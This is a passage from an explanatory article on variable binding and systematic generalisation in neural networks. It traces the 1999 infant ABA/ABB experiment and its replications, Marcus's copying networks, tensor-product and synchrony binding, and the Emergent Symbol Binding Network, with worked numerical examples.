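# Variable Binding in Neural Networks: Stable Keys and Systematic Generalisation

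## Variables, values and the test with unseen entities

Variable binding links a place in a rule to the particular item that fills it on a given occasion. It is a long-standing topic in cognitive science and an active one in machine learning. A person who understands the rule "the third item repeats the first" can apply it to items they have never seen. Neural networks often learn such a rule for the items in their training data but fail on others. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether a network needs an internal counterpart of a variable to apply rules to new items, and whether that counterpart has to stay the same from one item to the next.

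Suppose one line of a computer program reads x = 7 and a later line reads x = 12. The letter x is a variable, a place that different things can fill, and 7 and 12 are its values. When the computer runs each line, it binds x to a value by recording a link between them, so that it can later find the number from the name. The instruction y = x + 2 gives 9 after the first line and 14 after the second, although it contains neither 7 nor 12. It works by indirection, using one thing (here a name) to refer to another and fetch it. According to *Emergent Symbols Through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020; conference version 2021), variable binding needs both a mechanism for indirection and a scheme in which one of the two linked representations codes for the variable and the other for its value. Older papers call the variable a "role" and the value a "filler".

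Variables reduce the number of rules a system needs. Li (2022), in *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization*, gives the example of a rule that X barks if X is a dog. Because X is a variable, this one rule covers every dog. A system without variables would need a separate rule for each dog it knows and would have no rule for a new dog.

The running example uses two patterns of three items. "Ga ti ga" and "li na li" follow the pattern ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. "Ga ti ti" follows ABB, in which the third repeats the second. A and B are variables, and the syllables are their values. Entities are the items from which an experimenter builds problems, such as the syllables here or the pictures and words used in other experiments.

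### How a network stores an item and finds it again

A network works on lists of numbers, called vectors. An encoder turns a raw input into a vector that the rest of the network can use, called the input's embedding. In the experiments of Webb and colleagues, the raw input is a 32 × 32 greyscale picture of a single character, or 1,024 numbers, and the encoder turns it into a much shorter embedding. The encoder is trained along with the rest of the network, so the embeddings are learned rather than chosen by hand.

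A network usually compares two embeddings by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Let the embedding of "ga" be (2, 0) and that of "ti" be (0, 2). The dot product of "ga" with itself is 2×2 + 0×0 = 4, and that of "ga" with "ti" is 0. A larger dot product generally indicates greater similarity, but the dot product also grows with the length of the vectors, so (2, 0) scores higher against (3, 0) than against itself.

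Softmax turns a set of such scores into positive weights that add up to one. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Scores of 4 and 0 become weights of about 0.98 and 0.02. The highest score gets most of the weight, but the other weights never reach zero.

A network that processes a sequence needs some memory of earlier items. A recurrent network keeps this memory in an internal state, a single vector that it recomputes at each step from the previous state and the new input. Because everything it retains has to fit into that vector, some designs add an external memory, a growing list of stored pairs. Suppose each pair joins a vector for a place in the sequence to the embedding of the item that filled it. After "ga ti", the memory holds (first place, "ga") and (second place, "ti"). When "ga" arrives again, the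 network takes the dot product of its embedding with each stored embedding and gets 4 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.98 and 0.02, and the network uses them to compute a weighted sum of the two place vectors. The result is almost exactly the vector for "first place". The network has used an entity to retrieve its variable, which is indirection from value to variable.

If the syllables were "wo fe wo" instead, the same vector would come back, provided that the encoder gives "wo" and "fe" clearly different embeddings and that the vector for "first place" does not change with the syllable in that place. Most questions about stable codes concern the second condition.

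Attention is a lookup of the same kind, and it is the central operation of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. From each item's embedding the network computes three further vectors, using weights it has learned: a query, an attention key and an attention value. To update item *i*, it compares that item's query with the attention key of every item and mixes the attention values accordingly:

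$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_j$$

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the queries, attention keys and attention values, and *d* is the number of entries in a query. Dividing by √*d* stops the scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries. The attention key determines which queries an item matches, and the attention value is what the item contributes when it matches.

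### Two usages of the word "key"

The word "key" can be confusing in this literature. In their memory-network paper, Webb and colleagues call the vector that represents a variable a key and the embedding of the entity bound to it a value. Their network compares a new embedding with the stored values and retrieves keys, whereas attention compares a query with keys and retrieves values.

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) describe the same network in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, a review that shares two authors with the earlier paper, but they swap the two terms, calling the entity's embedding the "key" and the vector for the variable the "value". They explain that this matches the terms for two other networks in the review. A sentence such as "the keys do not depend on the input image", which is a central claim in the first paper's terms, is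 therefore false in the review's terms.

From here on, "key" and "value" have their older meanings. A key is the vector a network stores to represent a variable, and a value is what fills the variable. The key and value vectors inside a transformer are always called "attention keys" and "attention values".

### Training on some entities, testing on others

Systematic generalisation means applying a learned rule correctly to entities or combinations that were absent from training. Li defines it in terms of recombination. A model that has seen blue rectangles and green triangles should also handle blue triangles, where only the pairing of colour and shape is new. A harder test uses held-out entities, which never occur in training.

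Webb and colleagues built both kinds of test from one set of 100 images, each a different character. They withheld *m* of the images, trained on problems made from the rest, and tested on problems made only from the withheld ones. In the version of the task that uses the running example, a network is shown a complete row of three images following ABA, ABB or AAA, then a second row without its last image, and must pick the missing one from four choices. They set *m* at 0, 50, 85 or 95. At 95, training uses five images, enough for only a few hundred distinct problems.

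With *m* at 0, the test problems contain the same images as training in new arrangements. A network that had merely memorised its problems would still fail, since the training set holds 10,000 problems out of roughly a billion possible ones. But a network could pass without anything resembling a variable. Suppose the only rule were ABA, and the network had learned 100 separate facts of the form "if this image comes first, choose it again for the third place". Those facts would cover all 9,900 ways to pick a first and a second image from 100, including pairs that never occurred together in training. They would not cover a withheld image, so only the test with withheld images can distinguish a network that has learned a general rule about places from one that has learned a separate rule for each image.

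The withheld images are not entirely unfamiliar, because they are printed characters of the same size and format as the training images. An encoder that has learned to tell some characters apart has a fair chance of telling others apart, so the test requires transfer to new members of a familiar kind.

### The infant experiment of 1999

The ABA and ABB patterns, and the requirement that test items be unfamiliar, come from *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues, 1999), published in *Science* as an argument about what kind of learning a mind needs. Earlier work had shown that infants could distinguish new sentences that fitted an artificial grammar from new sentences that did not, but the experimenters had built the test sentences by rearranging the training words. An infant could succeed by noticing that one word never followed another, which is the same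 weakness that the test on new arrangements has.

Marcus and colleagues tested infants on sentences made entirely of new words. In the first experiment, 16 infants heard about two minutes of synthesised speech, consisting of 16 three-syllable sentences repeated three times each. Half of the infants heard only ABA sentences and half only ABB. They were then tested in 12 trials with new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" (ABA) and "wo fe fe" (ABB). In each trial, a light flashed to one side while a speaker behind it repeated a sentence, and the researchers measured how long the infant looked at the light. Infants looked for an average of 9.0 seconds when the sentence broke the pattern they had heard and 6.3 seconds when it followed the pattern, and 15 of the 16 showed this difference.

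Two further experiments addressed two simpler explanations. In the first experiment, some ABA training sentences had the same sequence of voiced, unvoiced and voiced consonants as the ABA test sentences, so an infant might have learned the sequence of sounds. The second experiment removed this clue by using training syllables that all began with voiced consonants, and 15 of 16 infants again looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern (7.35 seconds against 5.6). An infant might also have noticed only that ABB contains an immediate repetition and ABA does not, so the third experiment compared ABB with AAB, which both contain one. All 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern (8.5 seconds against 6.4). However, as Marcus and colleagues acknowledge in a note, an infant who attended only to the last two syllables could still have told the patterns apart.

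Marcus and colleagues then gave the task to a simple recurrent network, a popular model of language learning at the time, which failed because of how training changes weights. If each word has its own input unit, the weights leading out of that unit change only when the word occurs. The weights for a word that never occurs keep their initial values, so nothing learned about "ga" carries over to "wo". Units that stand for phonetic features help only to the extent that the new words reuse the old features in the old sequences, which the second and third experiments were designed to prevent. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn rules that relate variables to one another, for instance that the third word must be the same as the first. They added that their criticism was of networks that have no explicit representation of variables, and they pointed to less well-known networks that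 do have one.

Replies came within months. Altmann and Dienes wrote in Science that a popular class of network could model aspects of the infant data after all. Seidenberg and Elman (1999), in *Networks are not ‘hidden rules’*, defended a network they had trained, with explicit feedback, to sort sequences by whether they fit the pattern. It then correctly sorted sequences of new syllables. Marcus had objected that the rule was in the feedback, because whatever supplies the right answers has to compute whether any two syllables are the same. They answered that a training signal does not turn a network into a rule system: "the bit is not a variable and the network is not a rule". Both points seem right. Marcus was asking where the information about sameness came from, while Seidenberg and Elman were asking what sort of mechanism ended up using it.

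Christiansen and Curtin, in the same correspondence, took an existing network for splitting speech into words and found that its internal states after each test sentence distinguished consistent sentences from inconsistent ones. Marcus replied that with only four distinct test sentences and 80 internal units, some way of dividing the sentences was almost bound to exist, and that it need not play any part in what the network does. The same caution applies to any attempt to identify variables from a network's internal vectors. Twenty years later, *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) found the debate still unsettled.

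Two later replications found little or no evidence of the effect. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the second experiment with the original recordings and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. Looking times were 6.60 seconds for inconsistent sentences and 6.52 for consistent ones. Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, ran a version in 30 laboratories with new syllables chosen to be distinct across many languages. They tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months, analysed 650, and found no effect overall and none in 30 of their 31 samples. Their data were about 30 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. Earlier studies, when pooled, did show an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations, smaller than the 0.76 to 1.19 in the original three experiments, but Geambașu and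 colleagues point out that this pool showed signs of publication bias.

The Dutch infants may, however, have found the English-sounding syllables so novel that two minutes was too short to learn the pattern. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) stress how hard it is to tell, when looking times show no effect, whether the ability is missing or the method is at fault. Teams are now repeating the rule-learning study with brain and pupil measurements. Still, the claim that seven-month-olds extract such rules from two minutes of speech no longer has good support, although Webb and colleagues repeat it as established when they introduce their version of the task.

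The argument against the simple recurrent network does not depend on the infant results. Weights that training does not change hold no learned knowledge, and older children and adults clearly do extend rules to words they have just heard. The ABA task with held-out items is therefore still a useful test of networks.

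## Why a variable should be represented apart from its value

The recurrent network that Marcus and colleagues tested in 1999 could not extend the ABA pattern to new syllables, because nothing it had learned applied to them. One proposed solution is an internal code for "first item" that stays the same whether the first item is "ga" or "wo".

A rule like ABA applies to every value of its variables, including syllables the network has never seen. Suppose the part of the network that applies the rule receives only codes for the variables, never the syllables themselves. If the code for "first item" changes with the syllable, a new syllable gives that part an input unlike those in its training. Trained networks are unreliable on such inputs, so the code should not change with the value.

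If the code is the same for "wo" as for "ga", the part of the network that applies the rule receives the same input in both cases and must respond in the same way, whatever its training. The claim that a changing code causes errors is a generalisation about trained networks, and may not hold for a particular one. The argument also assumes indirection. The response must be something like "choose whatever came first", which is the same for all syllables, and another part of the network must then find the syllable.

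### Where the argument comes from

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that someone who can think one thing can also think certain related things. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary", for example, also understands "Mary loves John". They took this as evidence that the mind operates on symbols that combine according to a syntax. In *How Limited Systematicity Emerges*, O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues condense this position into two principles, one of which is that processes can work on the form of a representation while ignoring its content. The idea that the part applying a rule need not receive the value comes from this principle.

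The systematicity argument is mostly about familiar items in new arrangements, so it does not settle what happens with a new item. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could have the structure they wanted, but they thought such a network would show how a brain implements a symbol system rather than offer an alternative to one.

*Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003), a chapter of the 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, concentrates on rules that apply to every member of a class and give each input its own output, such as copying or adding "-ing" to a verb. English speakers readily form "outgorbacheving" from a verb they have just met. These rules are a good test of generalisation to unseen values because a new input requires a new output, which memory cannot supply. Deciding whether a number is odd or even is a weaker test because there are only two answers, and many mechanisms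 could reach them.

The requirement that a variable's code be independent of its value comes from Holyoak and Hummel's *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture* (2000). They require a binding to be dynamic, so that the mind can make and break it on the spot, and independent of what it binds, so that neither the role nor the filler changes its identity. They take written notation as their model. In loves(John, Mary), the first slot marks the lover, and putting John there alters neither "John" nor "loves".

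A rule about jealousy illustrates the need to represent a variable apart from its value: if one person loves a second, and the second loves a third, then the first is jealous of the third. If John loves Mary and Mary loves George, then John is jealous of George. The general similarity of these facts to the rule might suggest that somebody is jealous, but to work out who, the reasoner has to keep track of which person fills which place in the rule and carry that over to the conclusion.

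Their notion of independence applies to both the key and the filler in a binding. Most of their examples concern the filler, such as John, who should be recognisably the same whether he loves or is loved. Key stability means that "first item" also stays the same, whoever or whatever is first.

### A network that copies only even numbers

The best-known demonstration that networks go wrong on unfamiliar inputs uses four-digit binary numbers. Suppose the training examples are 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, and the right output for each is the number itself. When Marcus asked people what the output should be for 1111, they said 1111. The examples fit 1110 equally well, because every training output ends in 0.

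Marcus trained a network only on even binary numbers, which end in 0. The network had one input unit and one output unit for each digit, with a small hidden layer between them. Given 1111, it generally produced 1110.

The cause lies in backpropagation, the usual training method, which changes each weight by an amount of the form

$$\Delta w_{ji} = \eta\,\delta_j\,a_i$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the activity of the sending unit, *δ<sub>j</sub>* is an error signal at the receiving unit, and *η* is a small constant. The last input unit is 0 throughout training, so its outgoing weights stay fixed, as they did for the unheard syllables in the 1999 network. The error signal at an output unit depends on that unit's own target. The last output unit's target is always 0, so it learns to output 0, and the other three units' success at copying doesn't help it learn to copy.

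A version with no hidden layer, in which each output is just a weighted sum of the inputs, makes the result easy to check. If *W* is the table of weights, then

$$W(1,1,1,1) = W(1,1,1,0) + W(0,0,0,1)$$

The first term is a training example, and the network has learned to output 1110 for it. The second term selects the weights from the last input unit, which still have their small random starting values. The output is therefore 1110 plus a little noise, and more training on even numbers would not change that.

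Marcus found that what a network learned about the last digit for one rule did not carry over to another. His network had an extra input unit that selected between copying a number and inverting it (turning each 1 into 0 and each 0 into 1). It learned inversion on all 16 numbers and copying on only the even ones. It still could not copy 1111, although the last input unit had been active in half of the inversion examples.

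No training output ended in 1, and the network extended that pattern when it answered 1110. Marcus does not regard this answer as a mathematical mistake. It is a defect only if the network is meant to model something that people generalise freely.

The same type of network could have represented copying. A weight of 1 from each input unit to its own output unit, and 0 everywhere else, copies every number, and Marcus points out that this is essentially the wiring of a copy circuit in a digital chip. But backpropagation does not find these weights from even numbers alone. Marcus also describes a simpler network that does generalise. It has one input unit, whose activity is the number itself, connected by a single weight to one output unit. Training on a few examples such as 3 → 3 sets the weight to 1, and the network then copies 4 or 3,252. However, it can learn almost nothing except multiplication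 by a constant, so it could never learn which telephone number belongs to which person.

Neither the copy circuit nor the one-weight network has a code for a variable that is separate from its value. They treat all values alike because they apply the same operation to every value. A network can also apply a rule uniformly by keeping the value away from the part that applies the rule. Of these two approaches, only the second needs a stable code, and Webb and colleagues chose it. In their network, the stream that carries image embeddings interacts with the stream that applies the rule only through bindings in memory.

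The copying example is weaker evidence about pictures than about digits. A new picture of a character activates many of the same pixels as the training pictures, so input units that were inactive in training cannot fully explain why networks fail on held-out images. For images, the evidence is only that many networks do fail. Holyoak and Hummel describe an early failure that involves neither pictures nor digits. St. John trained a network on a million short texts, built from 136 concepts, in which a person decides to go somewhere and then drives there. Given the new sentence "George decided to go to the airport", the network typically had George drive to the restaurant or the beach, which were destinations in its training stories. It had learned particular destinations, not the rule that people drive to where they have decided to go.

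### Joint codes, tensor products and synchronous firing

The most direct way for a network to record that "ga" is the first item is to have a unit that is active only when "ga" is first, another for "ti" first, another for "ga" second, and so on. This is a joint code, which the literature usually calls a conjunctive code. Brains seem to use something like it in places, since some neurons respond most strongly when a particular object is in a particular position. But a network has no unit for "wo" first unless somebody built one in advance, and it needs a unit for every combination of variable and value, so 4 variables and 128 values require 512 units.

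*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) offered a more general scheme, partly in answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It assigns a vector *r* to each variable and a vector *f* to each value, and binds them by taking their tensor product, the table of all products of an entry of *f* with an entry of *r*. It represents several bindings as the sum of their tables.

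Take the embeddings from the running example, "ga" = (2, 0) and "ti" = (0, 2), and let the vectors for "first item" and "second item" be (1, 1) and (1, −1). The record of "ga ti" is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

We find the first item by taking the dot product of each row of the table with (1, 1) and dividing by 2, the dot product of (1, 1) with itself. The top row gives (2 + 2)/2 = 2 and the bottom row gives (2 − 2)/2 = 0, so the first item is (2, 0), or "ga".

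Now put a new syllable "wo", with the embedding (1, 3), in the first place. The record becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Every entry is different, but the same procedure still gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the two numbers that represent "wo". Smolensky proved that exact recovery is possible whenever the vectors for the variables are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. The procedure depends only on those vectors, so it works for any value, including one the network has never processed.

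A part of the network that compared whole records would see things differently, as the dot product of two bindings shows:

$$(r\otimes f)\cdot(r'\otimes f')=\sum_{i,j} r_i f_j\, r'_i f'_j=(r\cdot r')(f\cdot f')$$

The similarity between two tensor-product bindings is the similarity of their roles, *r*·*r*′, multiplied by the similarity of their fillers, *f*·*f*′. For "ga" first and "ti" first, the variable is the same and *r*·*r*′ is 2, but *f*·*f*′ is 0, so the bindings have zero similarity even though both are about the first item. This is Holyoak and Hummel's main objection to tensor products. They also point out that if the role vector and the filler vector are both negated, the minus signs cancel and the binding is unchanged.

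They prefer binding by synchronous firing, an idea from neuroscience. Units for a role and units for its filler fire at the same moments, and units for other bindings fire at other moments. To represent that John loves Mary, the units for John fire in step with those for "lover", and the units for Mary in step with those for "beloved". To represent that Mary loves John, the same units fire, but their timing changes so that Mary is paired with "lover" and John with "beloved".

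Synchrony amounts to adding the two vectors instead of multiplying them. If roles and fillers use separate units, the similarity of two bindings is

$$\frac{r\cdot r'+f\cdot f'}{\lVert r+f\rVert\,\lVert r'+f'\rVert}$$

If two bindings have the same role but unrelated fillers, and all vectors have length 1, their similarity is 1/2, whereas the tensor product gives 0. The role units have the same pattern in both cases, so a part of the network connected only to those units receives the same input whatever the filler. Marcus reports that a reasoning system by Holyoak and Hummel, which binds by synchrony, does generalise the copying task.

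Each scheme has limits. Marcus notes that synchrony can hold only a few bindings at once, because a brain could probably keep fewer than ten firing phases apart, and that it cannot store facts long term. Tensor products need few units in simple cases. Marcus's example with 4 variables and 128 values takes 23 units instead of 512, but the number of units multiplies with each level of nesting, as when one phrase sits inside another.

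Holyoak and Hummel anticipated the reply that a tensor product need only record bindings, since similarity can be measured between its component vectors. They answered that even those vectors change with the binding, because John is represented by one set of units as the lover and an entirely different set as the beloved. This is true of the three-way product they discuss, in which the verb and each of its arguments has its own axis. In Smolensky's version, however, all fillers share one set of units, so John has the same vector in every role. The variable's vector, *r*, does not change either, and in the 2021 paper's terms it is the key. The stored record does change with the value, but a network can handle that if it has a procedure, fixed by *r*, for reading the record.

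### Networks that generalise with mixed codes

If a suitable reader can handle a changing record, perhaps networks can learn to be such readers. *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations* (O'Reilly and Busby, 2001) responds to the claim, which it attributes to Holyoak and Hummel among others, that joint codes prevent generalisation.

In their overlapping joint codes, each unit responds to several combinations of features and each combination activates several units. They show how few units this requires using displays of two coloured shapes. A network with only units for three colours and three shapes cannot distinguish a red circle and a green square from a red square and a green circle. Adding one unit that responds to a well-chosen set of combinations lets the network distinguish all 18 such displays.

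They then trained a network with 200 hidden units on pairs of objects in a 4 × 4 grid. Each object was a pattern of two active features out of eight, and training used 26 of the 28 possible objects. The network had to report what was at a location, where an object was, and whether one object was left of, right of, above or below the other. After training on about a quarter of the 62,400 possible displays, it was right about 95% of the time on familiar objects in new locations. Its results on the two objects it had never seen were roughly comparable, except that the error rate stopped falling at about 15% regardless of further training.

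This refutes the strong claim that a network whose units mix variables with values cannot generalise at all, but it is weaker evidence than the 95% suggests. In that condition the network had already seen 400 of the 416 possible pairings of a main object with a location, and "a quarter of the displays" refers to combinations that include the second object as well. The two new objects were new pairs of familiar features, since each of the eight features occurs in seven objects and training left out only two. They are closer to Li's blue triangle than to a syllable made of unknown sounds. O'Reilly and Busby also found some hidden units that coded for location regardless of the object and others that coded for the object regardless of location. The network had therefore developed some separate codes of its own, and the experiment does not show how much of the generalisation depended on them.

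A more general objection is that a reader can ignore the directions in which a code varies. Suppose the code for "first item" is (1, 0, *x*) and the code for "second item" is (0, 1, *x*), where *x* depends on the syllable. A reader that subtracts the second entry from the first gets 1 for "first item" and −1 for "second item", whatever *x* is. Cosine similarity, the usual measure, is only about 0.2 for the codes (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5), yet the reader gets 1 from both.

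The code need only be constant in the directions to which its reader is sensitive, which weakens the conclusion of the original argument. But the reader must learn to ignore *x*. If *x* takes many values in training and has nothing to do with the answer, training will push its weight towards zero. If *x* is always 0 in training, its weight never changes, for the same reason that the copying network failed. Suppose the weight started at 0.3. A new syllable with *x* = 5 then adds 1.5 to the result, so "second item" comes out as 0.5 instead of −1, which has the wrong sign. A stable code removes this risk. With a code that varies, correct reading depends on whether the training values happened to cover the directions in which new values will push the code.

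### A 2026 restatement of Marcus's requirements

Marcus listed five abilities that a system needs to generalise freely from limited data. It must be able to distinguish variables from particular instances, represent relations between variables, bind an instance to a variable, apply its operations to any instance, and work out the relations from examples. A system that met the first and fourth requirements by representing variables separately from their instances would keep the same code for a variable when its value changed, though Marcus did not list this as a requirement.

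*How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (Chuma, Otsuka and Sato, 2026) takes up Marcus's programme for a memory architecture designed for speed, low power and low cost. The paper's central requirement is an operation that works the same way for every value of a variable. Because the operation depends only on the role (the variable), a system can apply it to a new filler (a value) without extrapolating from earlier fillers. The system can also unbind a role, substitute another filler and bind again without changing the rest of the structure.

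Their binding operation works on strings of bits. It shifts the filler and combines it with the role by exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. In a four-bit toy version, let the role be 1100 and the filler 1010. Shifting the filler one place to the right, with the last bit moving to the front, gives 0101, and combining this with the role gives the stored string 1001. Combining 1001 with the role again gives back 0101, and undoing the shift recovers 1010. For the new filler 0011, the stored string is 0101, which differs from 1001 in two of the four places, and the same steps recover 0011. As with the tensor product, changing the value changes the stored code but not the procedure for reading it.

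In this formulation, a network needs operations over variables, and a stable code for the variable is one part of what it needs. Chuma and colleagues also claim that a network without such an operation will not acquire one by getting larger. They infer this from Marcus's analysis of small networks; they ran no comparison with language models and report no cognitive experiment. Researchers have to examine trained networks to find out whether they develop such an operation unaided.

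### Rules that depend on the kind of value

Some rules depend on properties of the value. Smolensky works through the example of the regular past tense in English. A verb that ends in a dental sound takes an extra syllable, as in "weeded". Other verbs take a "d" sound after a voiced consonant, as in "buzzed", and a "t" sound after an unvoiced one, as in "bussed". If the part of the network that applies this rule received only a code for "verb stem", it could not select the right ending.

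The argument still holds if the kind of ending is also treated as a variable. The rule then depends on a code for the stem, which should be the same for all stems, and a code for the final sound, which should be the same for all stems that end in that kind of sound. A newly invented verb has a new stem, but it can still be a familiar case of "ends in a voiced sound". The argument therefore supports a code that stays constant across differences that do not matter to the rule. For ABA, that means every difference between syllables, which is one reason the task is such a clean test.

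People do not always generalise freely. Marcus cites an experiment by Ghahramani, Wolpert and Jordan in which people pointed at targets with a computer mouse while the experimenters secretly distorted the feedback at one or two locations. They adjusted their movements, but the adjustment faded quickly with distance from those locations. A network with a perfectly stable code for "target" would model this poorly, because it would adjust everywhere. Marcus concludes that how widely people generalise has to be established separately in each domain.

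### What key stability is not

Most proposed systems for variable binding combine several useful features, so it is easy to credit one feature with a benefit that comes from another. Three properties are often confused with key stability.

A network also needs different keys for different variables. If "first item", "second item" and "third item" all had the same key, that key would be perfectly stable and also useless, since ABA and ABB would look the same. Smolensky gives the cost of keys that are merely similar. Suppose a network looks up the value of variable *i* by using the vector *r<sub>i</sub>* itself as the probe. The value of another variable *j* then leaks into the answer with a relative weight of

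$$\frac{r_i\cdot r_j}{\lVert r_i\rVert^2}$$

With *r<sub>i</sub>* = (1, 0) and *r<sub>j</sub>* = (0.6, 0.8), the answer contains the right value plus 0.6 times the wrong one. *Attention as Binding*, a conceptual review (Dhayalkar, 2026), argues similarly that if a transformer's attention keys stand for roles, attention retrieves fillers cleanly only to the extent that the keys are close to orthogonal, meaning their dot products are close to zero.

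Whether a network's keys are stable is also separate from whether it can look up a binding. Suppose a memory draws a new random vector for "first item" on every problem, stores it with "ga", and returns it when "ga" appears again. The lookup works perfectly, but the key is completely unstable. The part of the network that applies the rule receives an unfamiliar vector, which it can use only if it has learned to compare that vector with the others in the same problem. Conversely, a network with ideal keys may retrieve a mixture of two of them because its encoder barely distinguishes "wo" from "fe". It would get "wo fe wo" wrong, and an experimenter who looked only at its accuracy might blame the keys.

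Finally, a network can have a stable key and still be slow to change its binding. Marcus borrows an example from Jackendoff and Mataric about a driver who usually parks in lot L but one morning parks in lot E. At the end of the day the driver may head for lot L out of habit, but on reflection remembers lot E. The variable "where the car is" took a new value after a single occurrence, without slow retraining. Tensor products also allow quick changes, since a network can form and discard the table of products within one problem. Holyoak and Hummel count them as dynamic for this reason, but deny that they are independent. A network could instead have a fixed code for "where the car is" but store "lot L" in weights that take thousands of examples to alter. Its key would be stable, but it would still retrieve lot L after the driver had parked in lot E.

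## A network that stores variables and values separately

The driver in Marcus's parking example needs a code for "where the car is" that stays the same every day, and a link from that code to today's parking lot that can change after one occurrence. A network can have both if it stores keys and values in separate columns of an external memory and adds a row whenever a new item arrives. The keys can then stay fixed while the values beside them change from problem to problem. Webb and colleagues built such a network in their 2021 paper and called it the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN). "Emergent" refers to the keys, which are learned in training rather than written by hand.

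### What happens at each step

The ESBN processes the images in a problem one at a time. Its encoder turns each image into an embedding of 128 numbers. Its controller is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its internal state keeps. Its memory is a list of rows, each containing a key of 256 numbers and the embedding of one image. The memory starts empty for every problem and grows by one row per image. The network never changes a row after writing it.

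At step *t*, the encoder computes the embedding *z<sub>t</sub>* of the current image. The controller takes its own previous state, *h<sub>t−1</sub>*, and the key that came back from memory at the previous step, *r<sub>t−1</sub>*, and computes four things from them:

$$(\hat y_t,\; g_t,\; k_t,\; h_t) = f_s(h_{t-1},\, r_{t-1})$$

Here *ŷ<sub>t</sub>* is an answer, which counts only at the end of the problem, *g<sub>t</sub>* is a gate between 0 and 1, *k<sub>t</sub>* is the key for the current image, and *h<sub>t</sub>* is the new state.

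Then comes the lookup. The network takes the dot product of *z<sub>t</sub>* with every embedding already in memory and uses each score twice:

$$w_i = \text{softmax}_i(z_i\cdot z_t),\qquad c_i=\sigma(\gamma\, z_i\cdot z_t+\beta)$$

The softmax weights measure how well each stored image matches in comparison with the others. The sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), squeezes each score separately into the range from 0 to 1. The result, *c<sub>i</sub>*, is a confidence value, and it measures how good a match is in absolute terms. The numbers γ and β are learned. What comes back from memory is a weighted mixture of the stored keys:

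$$r_t = g_t\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} w_i\,(k_i \,\Vert\, c_i)$$

The double bar means that the network appends the confidence value to the key. At the first image there is nothing to look up, so *r*<sub>1</sub> is all zeros. Finally, the network writes *k<sub>t</sub>* and *z<sub>t</sub>* to memory as a new row. After the last image, it runs the controller once more to feed in the key retrieved for that image, and takes the answer from this extra step.

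The gate lets the controller weaken or block a retrieved key. The controller computes the gate before the lookup, so the gate can depend on the position in the sequence and on earlier retrievals, but not on the current image.

The controller's only inputs are its own state and the retrieved key with the confidence value attached, so it never receives an image embedding. It gets information about the images only through the weights and the confidence values, which depend only on dot products between embeddings. If two problems have the same dot products, the controller gets the same inputs in both, even if the problems have no image in common. ICLR Blog Track's *Symbolic Binding in Neural Networks through Factorized Memory Systems* puts the lookup before the controller's update, which is equivalent and perhaps easier to follow.

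The two streams still train together. The error signal from the answer passes back through the dot products to the encoder, so the encoder learns embeddings that make the lookups useful.

### "Ga ti ga" step by step

The running example embeds "ga" as (2, 0) and "ti" as (0, 2). Suppose that the first three keys in a trained network are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), that the gate is always 1, and that γ and β have their initial values of 1 and 0.

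| Item | Key written | Embedding stored beside it | Key retrieved | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ga" | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| "ti" | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.50 |
| "ga" | (0, 0, 1) | (2, 0) | (0.98, 0.02, 0) | 0.97 |

The second and third columns are the memory. It holds one row after the first item, two after the second and three after the third.

When "ti" arrives, the memory has a single row, and softmax over a single score always gives a weight of 1. The memory therefore returns the key for the first place even though "ti" is nothing like "ga", and only the confidence of 0.50 shows that the match is poor. When "ga" appears again, the controller receives almost exactly the key for the first place, with high confidence. It would receive (0.02, 0.98, 0) for "ga ti ti", and (0.5, 0.5, 0) for "ga ga ga", because both stored rows match equally well. The controller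 therefore receives a different input for each of the three patterns, and none of these inputs contains a syllable.

Now suppose the encoder gives "wo" the embedding (1.6, 1.2) and "fe" the embedding (−1.2, 1.6). The dot product of "wo" with itself is 4 and that of "wo" with "fe" is 0, as before. The last two columns of the table are therefore the same for "wo fe wo", and the controller goes through the same states. If "wo" were (1, 3) instead, its dot product with itself would be 10, and the confidence at the third item would be closer to 1 than to 0.97. New images can affect the controller only through differences in these dot products.

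The first two keys cannot vary in a trained network because the controller has received only zeros when it writes them. The third can depend on the images only through the confidence value from the second lookup.

A real problem also includes the second row and the answer options, for nine images in all. If the first row was ABA, the right option is the one that retrieves the key for the fourth place, the start of the second row. The controller has to track which option did so and output its number at the end.

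### Two forerunners

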